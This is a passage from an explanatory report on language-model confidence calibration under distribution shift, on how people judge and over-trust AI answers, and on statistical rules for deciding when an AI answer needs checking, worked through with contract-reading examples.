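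These results matter for systems that look up medical literature only when the model seems unsure. Looking up documents for every question raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy by 11.2 points on the specialist questions and by 2.4 points on the standard ones. Lookup helped most on the specialist questions, where the model's confidence was least useful for deciding when to do it.

### Moving a calibration method to new questions

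A developer who calibrates a model on one set of questions hopes that the correction will also work on others. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this with nine small reasoning models. Their method needs no graded answers. It samples two answers to each calibration question, records whether they agree, and learns from many such pairs what confidence to attach to a single answer. One version adjusts the model's token probabilities, and another first learns a new score from its internal activations. The table shows the average ECE when the calibration questions came from the same dataset as the test questions or from a different one:

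| Confidence | Math, same dataset | Math, different dataset | Factual, same dataset | Factual, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.293 | 0.290 |
| Adjusted token probability | 0.045 | 0.140 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Learned score, adjusted | 0.046 | 0.095 | 0.119 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 samples | 0.037 | 0.035 | 0.144 | 0.141 |

The first and last rows use no calibration questions, so they barely change. On math, adjusting the token probabilities more than halved the ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, but raised it when they came from different datasets. On factual questions, the adjustment still helped across datasets, though less. The learned score never did worse than the raw probabilities, but on math its advantage nearly disappeared when the dataset changed. Calibration transferred better between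 languages. On math problems in eight languages, the learned score reduced the ECE from 0.135 to 0.076 when it was calibrated on one group of languages and tested on another.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, instead trained models to state better confidences. They used math problems and rewarded both right answers and confidences close to the outcome. They then tested the models on three kinds of questions that this training had not included. These are the results for their 30-billion-parameter model:

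| Questions | Accuracy | ECE before training | ECE after training | AUROC after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, as in training | 0.817 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.797 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.580 | 0.248 | 0.025 | 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.570 | 0.298 | 0.111 | 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.049 | 0.887 | 0.399 | 0.673 |

On GPQA, the model was almost as well calibrated as on math, although its accuracy was much lower. On SimpleQA, training more than halved the ECE, but the model was still far too confident, with an average confidence of roughly 45% and an accuracy of 5%. This is likely because training on math helps a model detect errors in its reasoning, which is of little use when it has to recall an obscure fact. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter model was less well calibrated on GPQA than on math, with its ECE rising from 0.028 to 0.093.

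Some corrections have transferred well in every direction tested. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple correction curve on one of three question sets and applied it to the other two. They used five open models and three kinds of confidence, and had another model reword each answer to express the corrected confidence. Average calibration error fell in every transfer, by 12% to 62%. Sometimes a curve from another question set worked better than one from the same set. For confidence based on repeated samples, a curve fitted on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, cut the error on MMLU's exam questions by 62%, compared with 50% for MMLU's own curve.

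A correction transfers when the model is overconfident on both datasets or underconfident on both. Suppose a model's confidence is 0.9 but it is right 70% of the time on one dataset, so the correction lowers 0.9 to 0.7. On another dataset where it is right 60% of the time, the correction reduces the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.3 to 0.1. But where it is right 95% of the time, the correction increases the gap from 0.05 to 0.25. Most language models are overconfident on hard questions, so a correction from one hard dataset will often help on another, but it may do harm on an easy one.

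Variety in the calibration data may also help. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned open models on questions from 16 datasets to predict whether their own answers were right. The confidence estimates carried over to new types of question, and about 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat methods that only prompt the model. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a similar result with narrower data. Its separate confidence model learned from math and stayed well calibrated on factual questions.

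A rule that fails on a new dataset may have failed for reasons other than the shift in data. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) transferred a rule for accepting answers from NQ-Open, whose questions are Google searches, to TriviaQA, where it accepted none. The paper concludes that the two datasets differ too much for such a transfer. However, a rule based only on graded TriviaQA answers also accepted none, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

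### Internal features against output confidence

Huang and colleagues asked whether a model's internal workings could predict its errors better than its output probabilities could when prompts change. They relied on earlier research showing how models solve certain simple tasks. For example, to decide whether an item costs between two amounts, Llama 3 computes whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.

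Counterfactual simulation copies the activations that hold an intermediate result from a new prompt into prompts the model has already solved. If the model then gives the answers this result implies, it is probably solving the new prompt in the usual way, and its answer to the new prompt is likely to be right.

On the original price questions, this method had an AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.793 for output probability. After the researchers replaced the dollar sign with a lira sign, these fell to 0.856 and 0.631. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of ten altered settings.

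Internal activations did not always reliably predict whether an answer was right. A standard classifier that read the activations at the end of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.955 on the original price questions but only 0.627 after the currency changed. On the rephrased sentences about Mary and John, its AUROC fell from 0.822 to 0.444, which is worse than chance. The classifier had apparently learned features that correlated with right answers in the original prompts but played no part in producing them.

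Output probability was sometimes the better choice. On long prompts about Harry Potter, it scored 0.931, while counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. Counterfactual simulation also requires access to the model's activations and an explanation of how the model solves the task. Nobody has explained how a model reads a supplier's contract, so the bookkeeper can't use the method for now.

### Detecting unfamiliar questions

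A tester can look for unfamiliar questions without grading any answers. She turns each question into an embedding vector and trains a classifier to tell test questions from new ones. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two sets are probably similar in everything the vectors capture. If it does better, she may flag the new questions that look least like the test questions.

A flag means the test provides little evidence about a question, not that the answer is wrong. In the central example, half of the answers to unfamiliar questions are right. The flag helps with calibration only after someone has graded enough flagged answers to know how often they are right.

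She, Deng and colleagues trained such a classifier on their medical questions. It separated the specialist questions from the standard ones, but it didn't predict which specialist questions the model would get wrong, because it rated them all about equally unfamiliar. Using its output to correct Qwen2.5-32B's confidence left the AUROC at 0.503.

Detectors also miss changes that don't show in the question. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) distinguishes two cases. The text may leave out the relevant fact, as when the pasted pages don't say which country's law governs the contract, or it may state the fact but the embedding vector may lose it.

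### Estimating accuracy without graded answers

Importance weighting estimates accuracy in use from old grades and new, ungraded questions. It gives more weight to test questions of the kinds that have become more common. If $c_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the estimate from $n$ test questions is

$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i c_i \qquad \text{with} \qquad w_i = \frac{P_{\text{use}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{test}}(x_i)}$$

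In the central example, each familiar question gets a weight of $0.4/0.9 = 0.44$ and each unfamiliar one $0.6/0.1 = 6$. On a test of 1,000 questions, the AI answers 855 familiar questions and 50 unfamiliar ones correctly, so the estimate is $(855 \times 0.44 + 50 \times 6)/1000 = 0.68$, which is correct. The weighted estimate is less precise than the original test score, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points instead of 2, because it depends heavily on the 100 unfamiliar questions.

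The weights can reflect only features that the software detects. Lin and colleagues warn that hidden differences can make such estimates too optimistic, and they calculate how bad the result could be:

$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{estimated loss} + \rho\, C_Y C_D\, \sigma \nu$$

Loss measures the model's errors. The tester can calculate $\sigma$, which grows when the visible features predict the errors badly, and $\nu$, which grows when the weights are very uneven. The tester has to assume values for the other three factors. $C_Y$ describes how much the hidden features would add to predicting the errors, $C_D$ describes how much they would add to predicting the shift, and $\rho$ describes how closely those two effects are related. The added term is zero if the hidden features have nothing to do with the errors, or if they are equally common in the test and in use.

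Another method estimates accuracy in use from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, choose a confidence threshold so that the share of test answers above it equals the test accuracy. The share of new answers above that threshold is then the estimate. In their experiments, mostly with images, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. But the method works only if confidence falls when accuracy does. In the central example, confidence stays at 0.9, so the method would not detect the drop in accuracy to 68%.

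### Accuracy on the line

Models that do better on a test usually do better on shifted data too. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, plotted the two accuracies against each other for many image classifiers. For several shifts, including new photographs, satellite images and wildlife pictures, the models lay close to a line, largely regardless of their design or how long they were trained.

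Even when a line relates models' ordinary test scores to their accuracy on shifted data, that accuracy can be far lower than the test scores. A tester who knows the line can predict a new model's accuracy on the shifted data from its ordinary test score. To find the line, she normally needs graded answers from several models on the shifted data.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way around this. The share of questions on which two models agree also tends to follow a line, and measuring agreement requires no grades. When both relationships are strong, the two lines have nearly the same slope and intercept. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of test questions and 70% of new ones, and another pair agrees on 80% and 55%. The line through these points is $\text{new} = 1.5 \times \text{test} - 0.65$, so a model with a test accuracy of 88% should be right on about 67% of the new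 questions. (The published lines use a rescaled axis, but the method is the same.) The paper also found that when the line for accuracy is weak, the line for agreement is weak too, so a tester can use a weak agreement line as a sign not to rely on the estimate.

Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial distortions and for a set of tissue images. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the relationship can reverse. If some training labels are wrong and the data contain irrelevant features, a model can use those features to fit the wrong labels. The models with the highest test accuracy may then do worst on data where the irrelevant features differ.

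Agreement can also mislead, because it may rise under a shift even when the predictions are consistently wrong (*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, 2026). This is a particular danger with language models, which often share errors.

The medical results suggest that a nearly saturated test is a poor guide to performance on other questions. Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were within 1.5 percentage points of one another on the standard questions but up to 16.5 points apart on the specialist ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked first of the five models on the standard questions and third on the specialist ones. Five models are too few to disprove the regularity, but a developer could not have used the standard scores to choose the model that did best on the specialist questions.

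### Two worlds that look the same

A method can estimate accuracy from ungraded questions alone only if it makes assumptions about the shift. Suppose the firm receives 100 new contracts. Forty are of a familiar type, and the chatbot reads 38 of them correctly. The other 60 contain a renewal clause that none of the test contracts had, and the chatbot interprets it the same way each time. Its accuracy is 98% if that interpretation is right and 38% if it is wrong, but the ungraded contracts and the chatbot's answers are the same in both cases.

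The contracts, the chatbot's answers, its confidences and all the old grades are the same in both worlds. Any method that uses only this information must therefore give the same estimate in both. If the true accuracies are $A_1$ and $A_2$, an estimate $e$ satisfies

$$\max\bigl(|e - A_1|,\ |e - A_2|\bigr) \ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,|A_1 - A_2|$$

so it is off by at least 30 percentage points in one of them. Collecting another million ungraded contracts would not help, because they would look the same in both worlds too.

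Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions, finding a model's accuracy on new data is as hard as finding the best possible predictor for those data, so a method that could always grade the chatbot would have to be able to produce the right answers itself. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for systems that return a list of plausible answers instead of one. Without graded answers from the new setting, a system whose lists are reliable in both worlds must return needlessly long lists in one of the two.

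### Assumptions that rule out one of the worlds

The methods work when something links the test to the new setting:

| Assumption | What may change | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift with overlap | How often each kind of question comes up | The right answer to each question; every kind in use must also occur in the test |
| Label shift | How often each answer is the right one | The kinds of questions that go with each answer |
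| Bounded shift | Anything, up to a stated limit | The limit must hold |
| Stable confidence or agreement | The questions | The relation between accuracy and confidence or agreement |

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that estimation methods commonly assume covariate shift. Importance weighting gave the right answer in the central example because 10% of the test questions were unfamiliar and accuracy on each kind stayed the same. It can't help with the renewal clause because the test did not include it.

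If the bookkeeper knows only a limit on how much her mix of questions will shift, she can calculate a range for the model's accuracy instead of a single estimate. For example, if at most 60% of her questions will be unfamiliar and the accuracy on each kind holds, the model will be right at least 68% of the time.

A tester can use ungraded questions to detect a lack of overlap, for example by seeing that no test contract contains the new clause. Confirming that the right answers have stayed the same requires another source, such as a lawyer who knows that the rules on notice periods have not changed.

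Grading some answers from the new setting removes the need for most of these assumptions. If the firm checks 50 randomly chosen new contracts, a chatbot with an accuracy of 90.5% should get about 45 right, and one with an accuracy of 68% about 34. The weaker chatbot would reach 45 by luck less than once in a thousand such checks. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many graded answers. Han, Qu and colleagues found the same relationship for their lists of answers. They also showed that if the lists must be reliable for each possible right answer separately, the number of graded cases needed grows slightly faster than the number of possible answers.

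## How people judge AI answers

A firm that checks 50 new contracts learns how accurate its chatbot is on them. Most users never run such a check and go by their own experience, which corrects their trust only if they notice the errors. Suppose the chatbot gives the bookkeeper the wrong cancellation deadline for 20 of 100 contracts. The firm never tries to cancel most of these 20, and some of the wrong dates do no harm because they fall before the real deadline. If she discovers only two errors, the chatbot will seem 98% accurate when it is 80% accurate.

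Reading AI answers more carefully may not help people judge them, because people mostly ask about things they don't already know. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and 19% said they had received no false or inaccurate answer from a chatbot in the past 30 days. Some of them were probably right, but the survey could not count errors that respondents didn't notice.

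### Learning with and without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn how reliable an assistant is over several conversations. Psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time with some students and the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every student's original answer.

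The table shows how many students adopted the assistant's answer in the fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the assistant was always wrong.

| Experiment | Told the right answer each time? | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
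|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | no | 38% | 48% |

Students who heard the right answer after each conversation learned to discount a bad assistant, though not completely. Without that feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no measurable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% could be chance.)

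Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI starts high and is lost rather than gained. Their third experiment doesn't quite fit this. Feedback showing the assistant's good record raised adoption of its answers from 38% to 67%, so the students did gain trust. That trust led two thirds of them to give up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. They had learned how good the assistant was on average, but this didn't help them recognize when a particular answer was wrong.

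These conditions were extreme, because the researchers had instructed the model to persuade as effectively as it could and the questions were so tricky that students got only about half of them right on their own. The students still showed some ability to tell when the assistant was right. In the first conversation, which was always about a question they felt sure of, they gave up their own answer 84% of the time when the assistant was right and 57% when it was wrong.

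### What readers infer from an explanation

Without feedback, readers have to judge an answer by how it reads. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much readers can learn that way. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 model answers, shown with the question and the model's explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in free text.

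The researchers compared these judgments with the models' confidence, which they calculated from token probabilities and did not show to participants. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' judgments scored 0.59 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing. The token probabilities contained information about likely errors that was missing from the models' explanations.

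Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 55% of the time. Someone who judged them by their usual performance would have been too optimistic. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the low AUROC, because overestimating every answer by the same amount doesn't change AUROC.

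A second experiment varied the length of the explanations. The long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, while the shortest responses had about nine and gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Participants were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none).

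Participants also had less confidence in an answer that began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. In these cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. When they rejected a model's answer and chose another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. They could learn from a warning that an answer was doubtful, but not which of the other three to choose. The same warning would be more useful to the bookkeeper because she can call the supplier.

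### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. The experiments used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

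In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the groups not paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. Some people must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer instead of a right one they had or could have reached.

In another experiment, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Without AI, the average rating was 30 and 28% of the answers were right, so people were well calibrated on average if the ratings are read as probabilities. With AI, the average rating was 76 and 10% of the answers were right.

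The researchers then paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one. The table shows the results of the experiment in which they reminded participants of this rule before every question. The first two columns come from the paper, and the third is the remainder.

| Group | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 28% | 32% | 40% |
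| AI, no money | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, money | 16% | 8% | 76% |

At these rates, the paid group with AI would lose about 36 cents over the six questions, and the paid group without it about 3 cents. Payment made people more careful, and they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 and overrode it more often. But it did not bring the number of "I don't know" answers back to its former level. Under this payment rule, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI rated their confidence well above that, so answering made sense by their own estimate, but that estimate was too high.

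Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have been sensibly delegating to the AI, because its advice was usually wrong, but the participants had no way of knowing that. People who have mostly seen chatbots answer trivia correctly have some reason to defer to them. An AI that was usually right would have raised accuracy, so the drop from 27.5% to 9.2% isn't an estimate of AI's effect on accuracy in general. GPT-5.5 and two other recent models often answered five of the six questions correctly.

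The drop in "I don't know" answers is the more important result, because it shows that people rarely declined to answer even when the advice was bad. It also occurred when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested, as AI summaries do in search engines. In that experiment, unpaid participants declined to answer 35% of the questions without AI and 1% with it. Nobody has yet tested whether the effect is as large when the AI is usually right.

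### Conversation and tone

Jones and colleagues also compared the effect of a conversation to that of a hint that stated the answer without reasons. In their third experiment, where the advice in the last round was always wrong, 42% of students adopted it after a conversation and 17% after a hint. There was no sound argument for a wrong answer, so the extra persuasion came from something else, such as confident wording or plausible but false reasons.

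Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, told 477 people they were helping to test a new health chatbot and varied how conversational it was. The chatbot gave each person false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University).

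Some participants also saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, and others got an optional or compulsory button for checking it. The icon alone had no effect on trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it. They may have been more skeptical to begin with, which would exaggerate the button's benefit. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether checking would have reassured people about true ones.

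*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) similarly found that a warm tone made people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers. Whether they checked an answer depended on the person, since some users always checked and others never did. If that holds more widely, the people who follow a general reminder to check will mostly be those who would have checked anyway.

### Confidence labels and sources

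Showing users a confidence score might help them judge when to trust an AI's answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants first solved each puzzle alone. They then saw advice from a simulated AI, labeled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on half the puzzles.

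In one experiment, people solved puzzles with advice from an AI, and each piece of advice had a confidence label. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence and wrong advice low confidence. On seven others, the labels were reversed. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the labels fitted the advice and by 2 when they did not. Since the same AI supplied both kinds of label, the result shows that people follow labels, but not that they can tell good labels from bad ones. Models' stated confidence is also often too high.

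Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in June 2025, with 5,151 American AI users. Each saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. Half of the answer types were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of 500 mg for a blood pressure drug instead of 100 mg. The answer came with a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent confidence bubble, source icons, sources plus a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or nothing.

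On a five-point scale, people rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 on average when they saw a high-confidence indicator and 3.62 when they saw a low-confidence one. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong answers 3.62. The indicator therefore affected ratings as much as whether the answer was true, even though the researchers had attached it to right and wrong answers alike.

The differences between the types of indicator were small, and several types did not differ from having no indicator. After the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust. Neither null result is much evidence about whether indicators can improve calibration. The comparison of types averages over high and low confidence, so increases and decreases in trust partly cancel out. And a person who knows that an answer is wrong no longer needs an indicator. Users need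 an indicator that raises trust in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones, which indicators assigned without regard to correctness can't do.

In interviews, eight users disagreed about what a confidence percentage means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was right, and some as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One believed that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Even a perfectly calibrated score of 85% would give her a reason to skip the check it was meant to prompt.

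The interviewees valued sources because they could inspect them, but some admitted they would not bother when in a hurry. In the experiment, source icons slightly improved people's first impression of the chatbot compared with the percentage and the bubble. That isn't necessarily good, because the icons also appeared beside wrong answers, and people could not open the sources in the screenshot they were shown.

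### Uncertainty for words, steps or whole answers

A single confidence percentage doesn't show which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detail helps. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. Each of the other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or the text with uncertain words shaded red. Everyone could search the web and open links.

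Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, but they made people less confident in their own answers. People who saw the diagram also searched less and opened fewer links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. No display reliably improved accuracy, and the researchers think this may be because the questions were difficult.

The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the model wrote the other scores itself, and each display looked different. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this as realistic because each level of detail calls for its own method. Even so, nobody can tell whether the extra agreement came from the detail, the shading or the scores. Token probabilities may also be a poor basis for such a display, because they partly reflect the choice of wording.

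### Telling users about limitations

A developer can also warn users before they start. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to judge 15 predictions by an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each prediction came with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the parts of the image that influenced it. Five groups received different introductions beforehand, and only one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a great deal.

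This disclosure was the only introduction that reliably affected calibration, and it did so only for judgments of single predictions, not for trust in the system as a whole. Which 15 cases a person saw explained much more of the variation than the introduction did. Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, although the researchers had predicted that it would. This fits the results of Jones and colleagues, since participants never learned which predictions were right.

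Telling people how accurate a system is may work better than describing its weaknesses. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) describes an experiment in which people read game show transcripts and tried to tell who was lying. When a poor AI adviser helped them and they didn't know its quality, they did worse than they would have on their own, but their performance recovered once they knew how good it was. A good adviser improved their performance whether or not they knew its quality. Developers can disclose a system's accuracy only if they have measured it on the tasks that users bring.

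### Doubting right answers

Most of these experiments were designed to detect overtrust, and several could not detect undertrust because they used only wrong answers. Undertrust was clear in the study by Fregosi and colleagues, which calculated a score for people who first solved a puzzle wrongly and then received correct advice. A score above 1 means that they were more likely to stay wrong than to change to the right answer. The score was 0.53 when the advice had high confidence and 5.96 when it had low confidence, so most of them rejected correct advice if the AI seemed unsure.

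Warren and colleagues found that people lost more trust in a chatbot when it gave a wrong answer with high confidence, and they suggest that confidence indicators should err on the side of caution. That would reduce overtrust, but users would also reject more right answers. Which error is worse depends on the task. For a bookkeeper, accepting a wrong date is far worse than checking a right one.

People in Warren's experiment also rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, whatever the indicator and whether or not the answer was right. High stakes are a good reason to demand more certainty before acting, but they don't make an answer less likely to be true.

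Older research on advice found undertrust more often than overtrust. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically moved only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate, even when moving halfway would have been more accurate. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes newer experiments with a similar result. Advice improved people's performance, but less than it could have, because they paid too little attention to differences between advisers. These findings may be compatible with those on chatbots, because people hold on to opinions they already have but may have had none on an obscure film question.

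### Trust or reliance?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that researchers treat trust and reliance as different concepts but measure them in largely the same way, such as by counting how often people follow an AI's advice. This count doesn't show why someone followed the advice. A better confidence display might help a user who believes the chatbot too readily, but it would do little for one who has no time to check.

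Jones and colleagues point out that an unreliable system can only do damage if people adopt its conclusions or act on them. A reliable system likewise only does good if people rely on it. Their second experiment also shows that questionnaires can give a misleading picture of reliance. Students who had received no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). These ratings suggest the students had learned something, but they followed both assistants equally often.

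Counting how often people rely on a chatbot is therefore a better way than ratings to decide whether it is safe to use. Ratings may still help to explain the count, though Ventura and colleagues found that people barely distinguished between trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Several of the experiments on remedies have the opposite weakness to the one Benk and Sokol describe. Warren and colleagues asked only for ratings, and nobody knows whether a change of 0.15 on a five-point scale would make anyone check a drug dose.

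Benk and Sokol's second objection, which the reply doesn't address, is that both measures work only if someone knows the right answer. That is possible for a cancellation date, but not for whether the firm should stay with its supplier, which depends on the firm's goals and on events nobody can foresee. Talking to the chatbot may also change what the bookkeeper wants. For such decisions, Benk and Sokol would rather have an AI system help her work out her goals and options than give her a recommendation to accept or reject.

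## Deciding when to rely on an answer without checking it

A question about what a supplier's contract says usually has a right answer that an expert can look up, though the question of whether to stay with that supplier may not. Suppose a company that rents out office equipment wants an AI assistant to answer customers' questions about its contracts, such as when they can cancel and what a late return costs. The assistant saves staff little work if they check every answer first, but some customers will get wrong dates and fees if staff check none.

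### The cost rule

Let $e$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $L$ the cost of a wrong answer and $k$ the cost of a check. An unchecked answer costs $eL$ on average. A checked one costs $k$, assuming that the check catches every error. The company should therefore send an answer unchecked when

$$eL < k, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad e < \frac{k}{L}$$

A wrong answer costs this company 1,000 euros on average in refunds and lost business, and a specialist's check costs 20 euros. Skipping the check saves money only if the chance of error is below $20/1000 = 0.02, so an answer must have a better than 98% chance of being right. An assistant that is right 95% of the time falls well short, because errors would cost an average of 50 euros per unchecked answer, while skipping the check saves only 20.

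*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces rules of this kind to a 1970 paper by Chow, who weighed the losses from errors against the losses from declining to answer. A check that catches only 80% of errors is worth less, so the limit rises to $20/800$, or 2.5%.

### How many right answers are enough

To find out whether the error rate is below 2%, the company has to grade a sample of answers. If errors are independent, the chance that all $n$ answers are right is $(1-e)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

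$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Setting $3/n$ equal to 0.02 gives $n = 150$. An assistant with an error rate of 2% or more would give 150 right answers in a row less than 5% of the time.

If one answer in the sample is wrong, the company needs about 237 answers to support the same limit, and if two are wrong, about 315. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same calculation, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, to programs that control simulated robots. For a looser limit of 5%, at 90% confidence, it requires 45 trials if none fail, 77 if one fails and 105 if two fail.

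The company has to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose it passes an assistant that makes no errors in 150 answers, but when it finds exactly one error, it grades 87 more answers and passes the assistant if those are all correct. An assistant with an error rate of exactly 2% would then have a 7.4% chance of passing instead of 5%.

Good assistants can also fail this test. An assistant with an error rate of 1%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting all 150 answers right. At an error rate of 0.2%, the chance is 74%.

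A common formula for sample sizes doesn't work when the expected accuracy is 100%. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (Rudd, Andrews and Tully, 2025) uses $n = z^2 m(1-m)/\epsilon^2$, where $m$ is the expected score, $\epsilon$ is the margin of error and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With a margin of 5 points, this gives a sample size of about 246 for an expected accuracy of 80%, but zero for an expected accuracy of 100%.

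The company also has to test each class of question separately. Suppose 90% of questions concern ordinary cancellation, where 0.5% of answers are wrong, and 10% concern early termination, where 15% are wrong. The overall error rate is 1.95%, just within the limit, but each unchecked answer about early termination costs an average of 150 euros. Testing four classes takes 600 answers without an error, or 150 per class. To be 95% confident in all four results together, the company needs about 219 per class. The tests add less work if staff would have checked the answers anyway during a trial period.

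Related questions provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a method for deciding how much human review an AI agent needs, and warn testers to account for cases that share a customer, patient or site. If the 150 questions concern only ten contracts, and the assistant reads each contract either entirely right or entirely wrong, the sample amounts to ten cases and the upper bound on the error rate is 26%.

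### Grading real questions

The bound holds only if the sample is a random selection of the questions customers ask. A high score on a public contract benchmark can't replace such a sample, because the benchmark contains different contracts and questions. Complaints are not a fair sample either. Rudd and colleagues point out that user feedback is skewed toward bad experiences.

The company might want to use old staff replies as reference answers, but these can be unreliable. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) describe building a support assistant at T-Tech. They found that about a quarter of the factual claims in past staff replies lacked full support in the documents and records available to the assistant. Even a correct reply may depend on a customer record that only staff can open.

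Imperfect grading raises the bound. If a grader catches only 80% of wrong answers, the company observes an error rate of $0.8e$, so $n$ answers with no detected error support a bound of $3/(0.8n)$. For the same bound, the company then needs 188 answers instead of 150, or 300 if the grader catches only half of the errors. The grader's error rate is also an estimate, which adds uncertainty, as in the correction for LLM judges.

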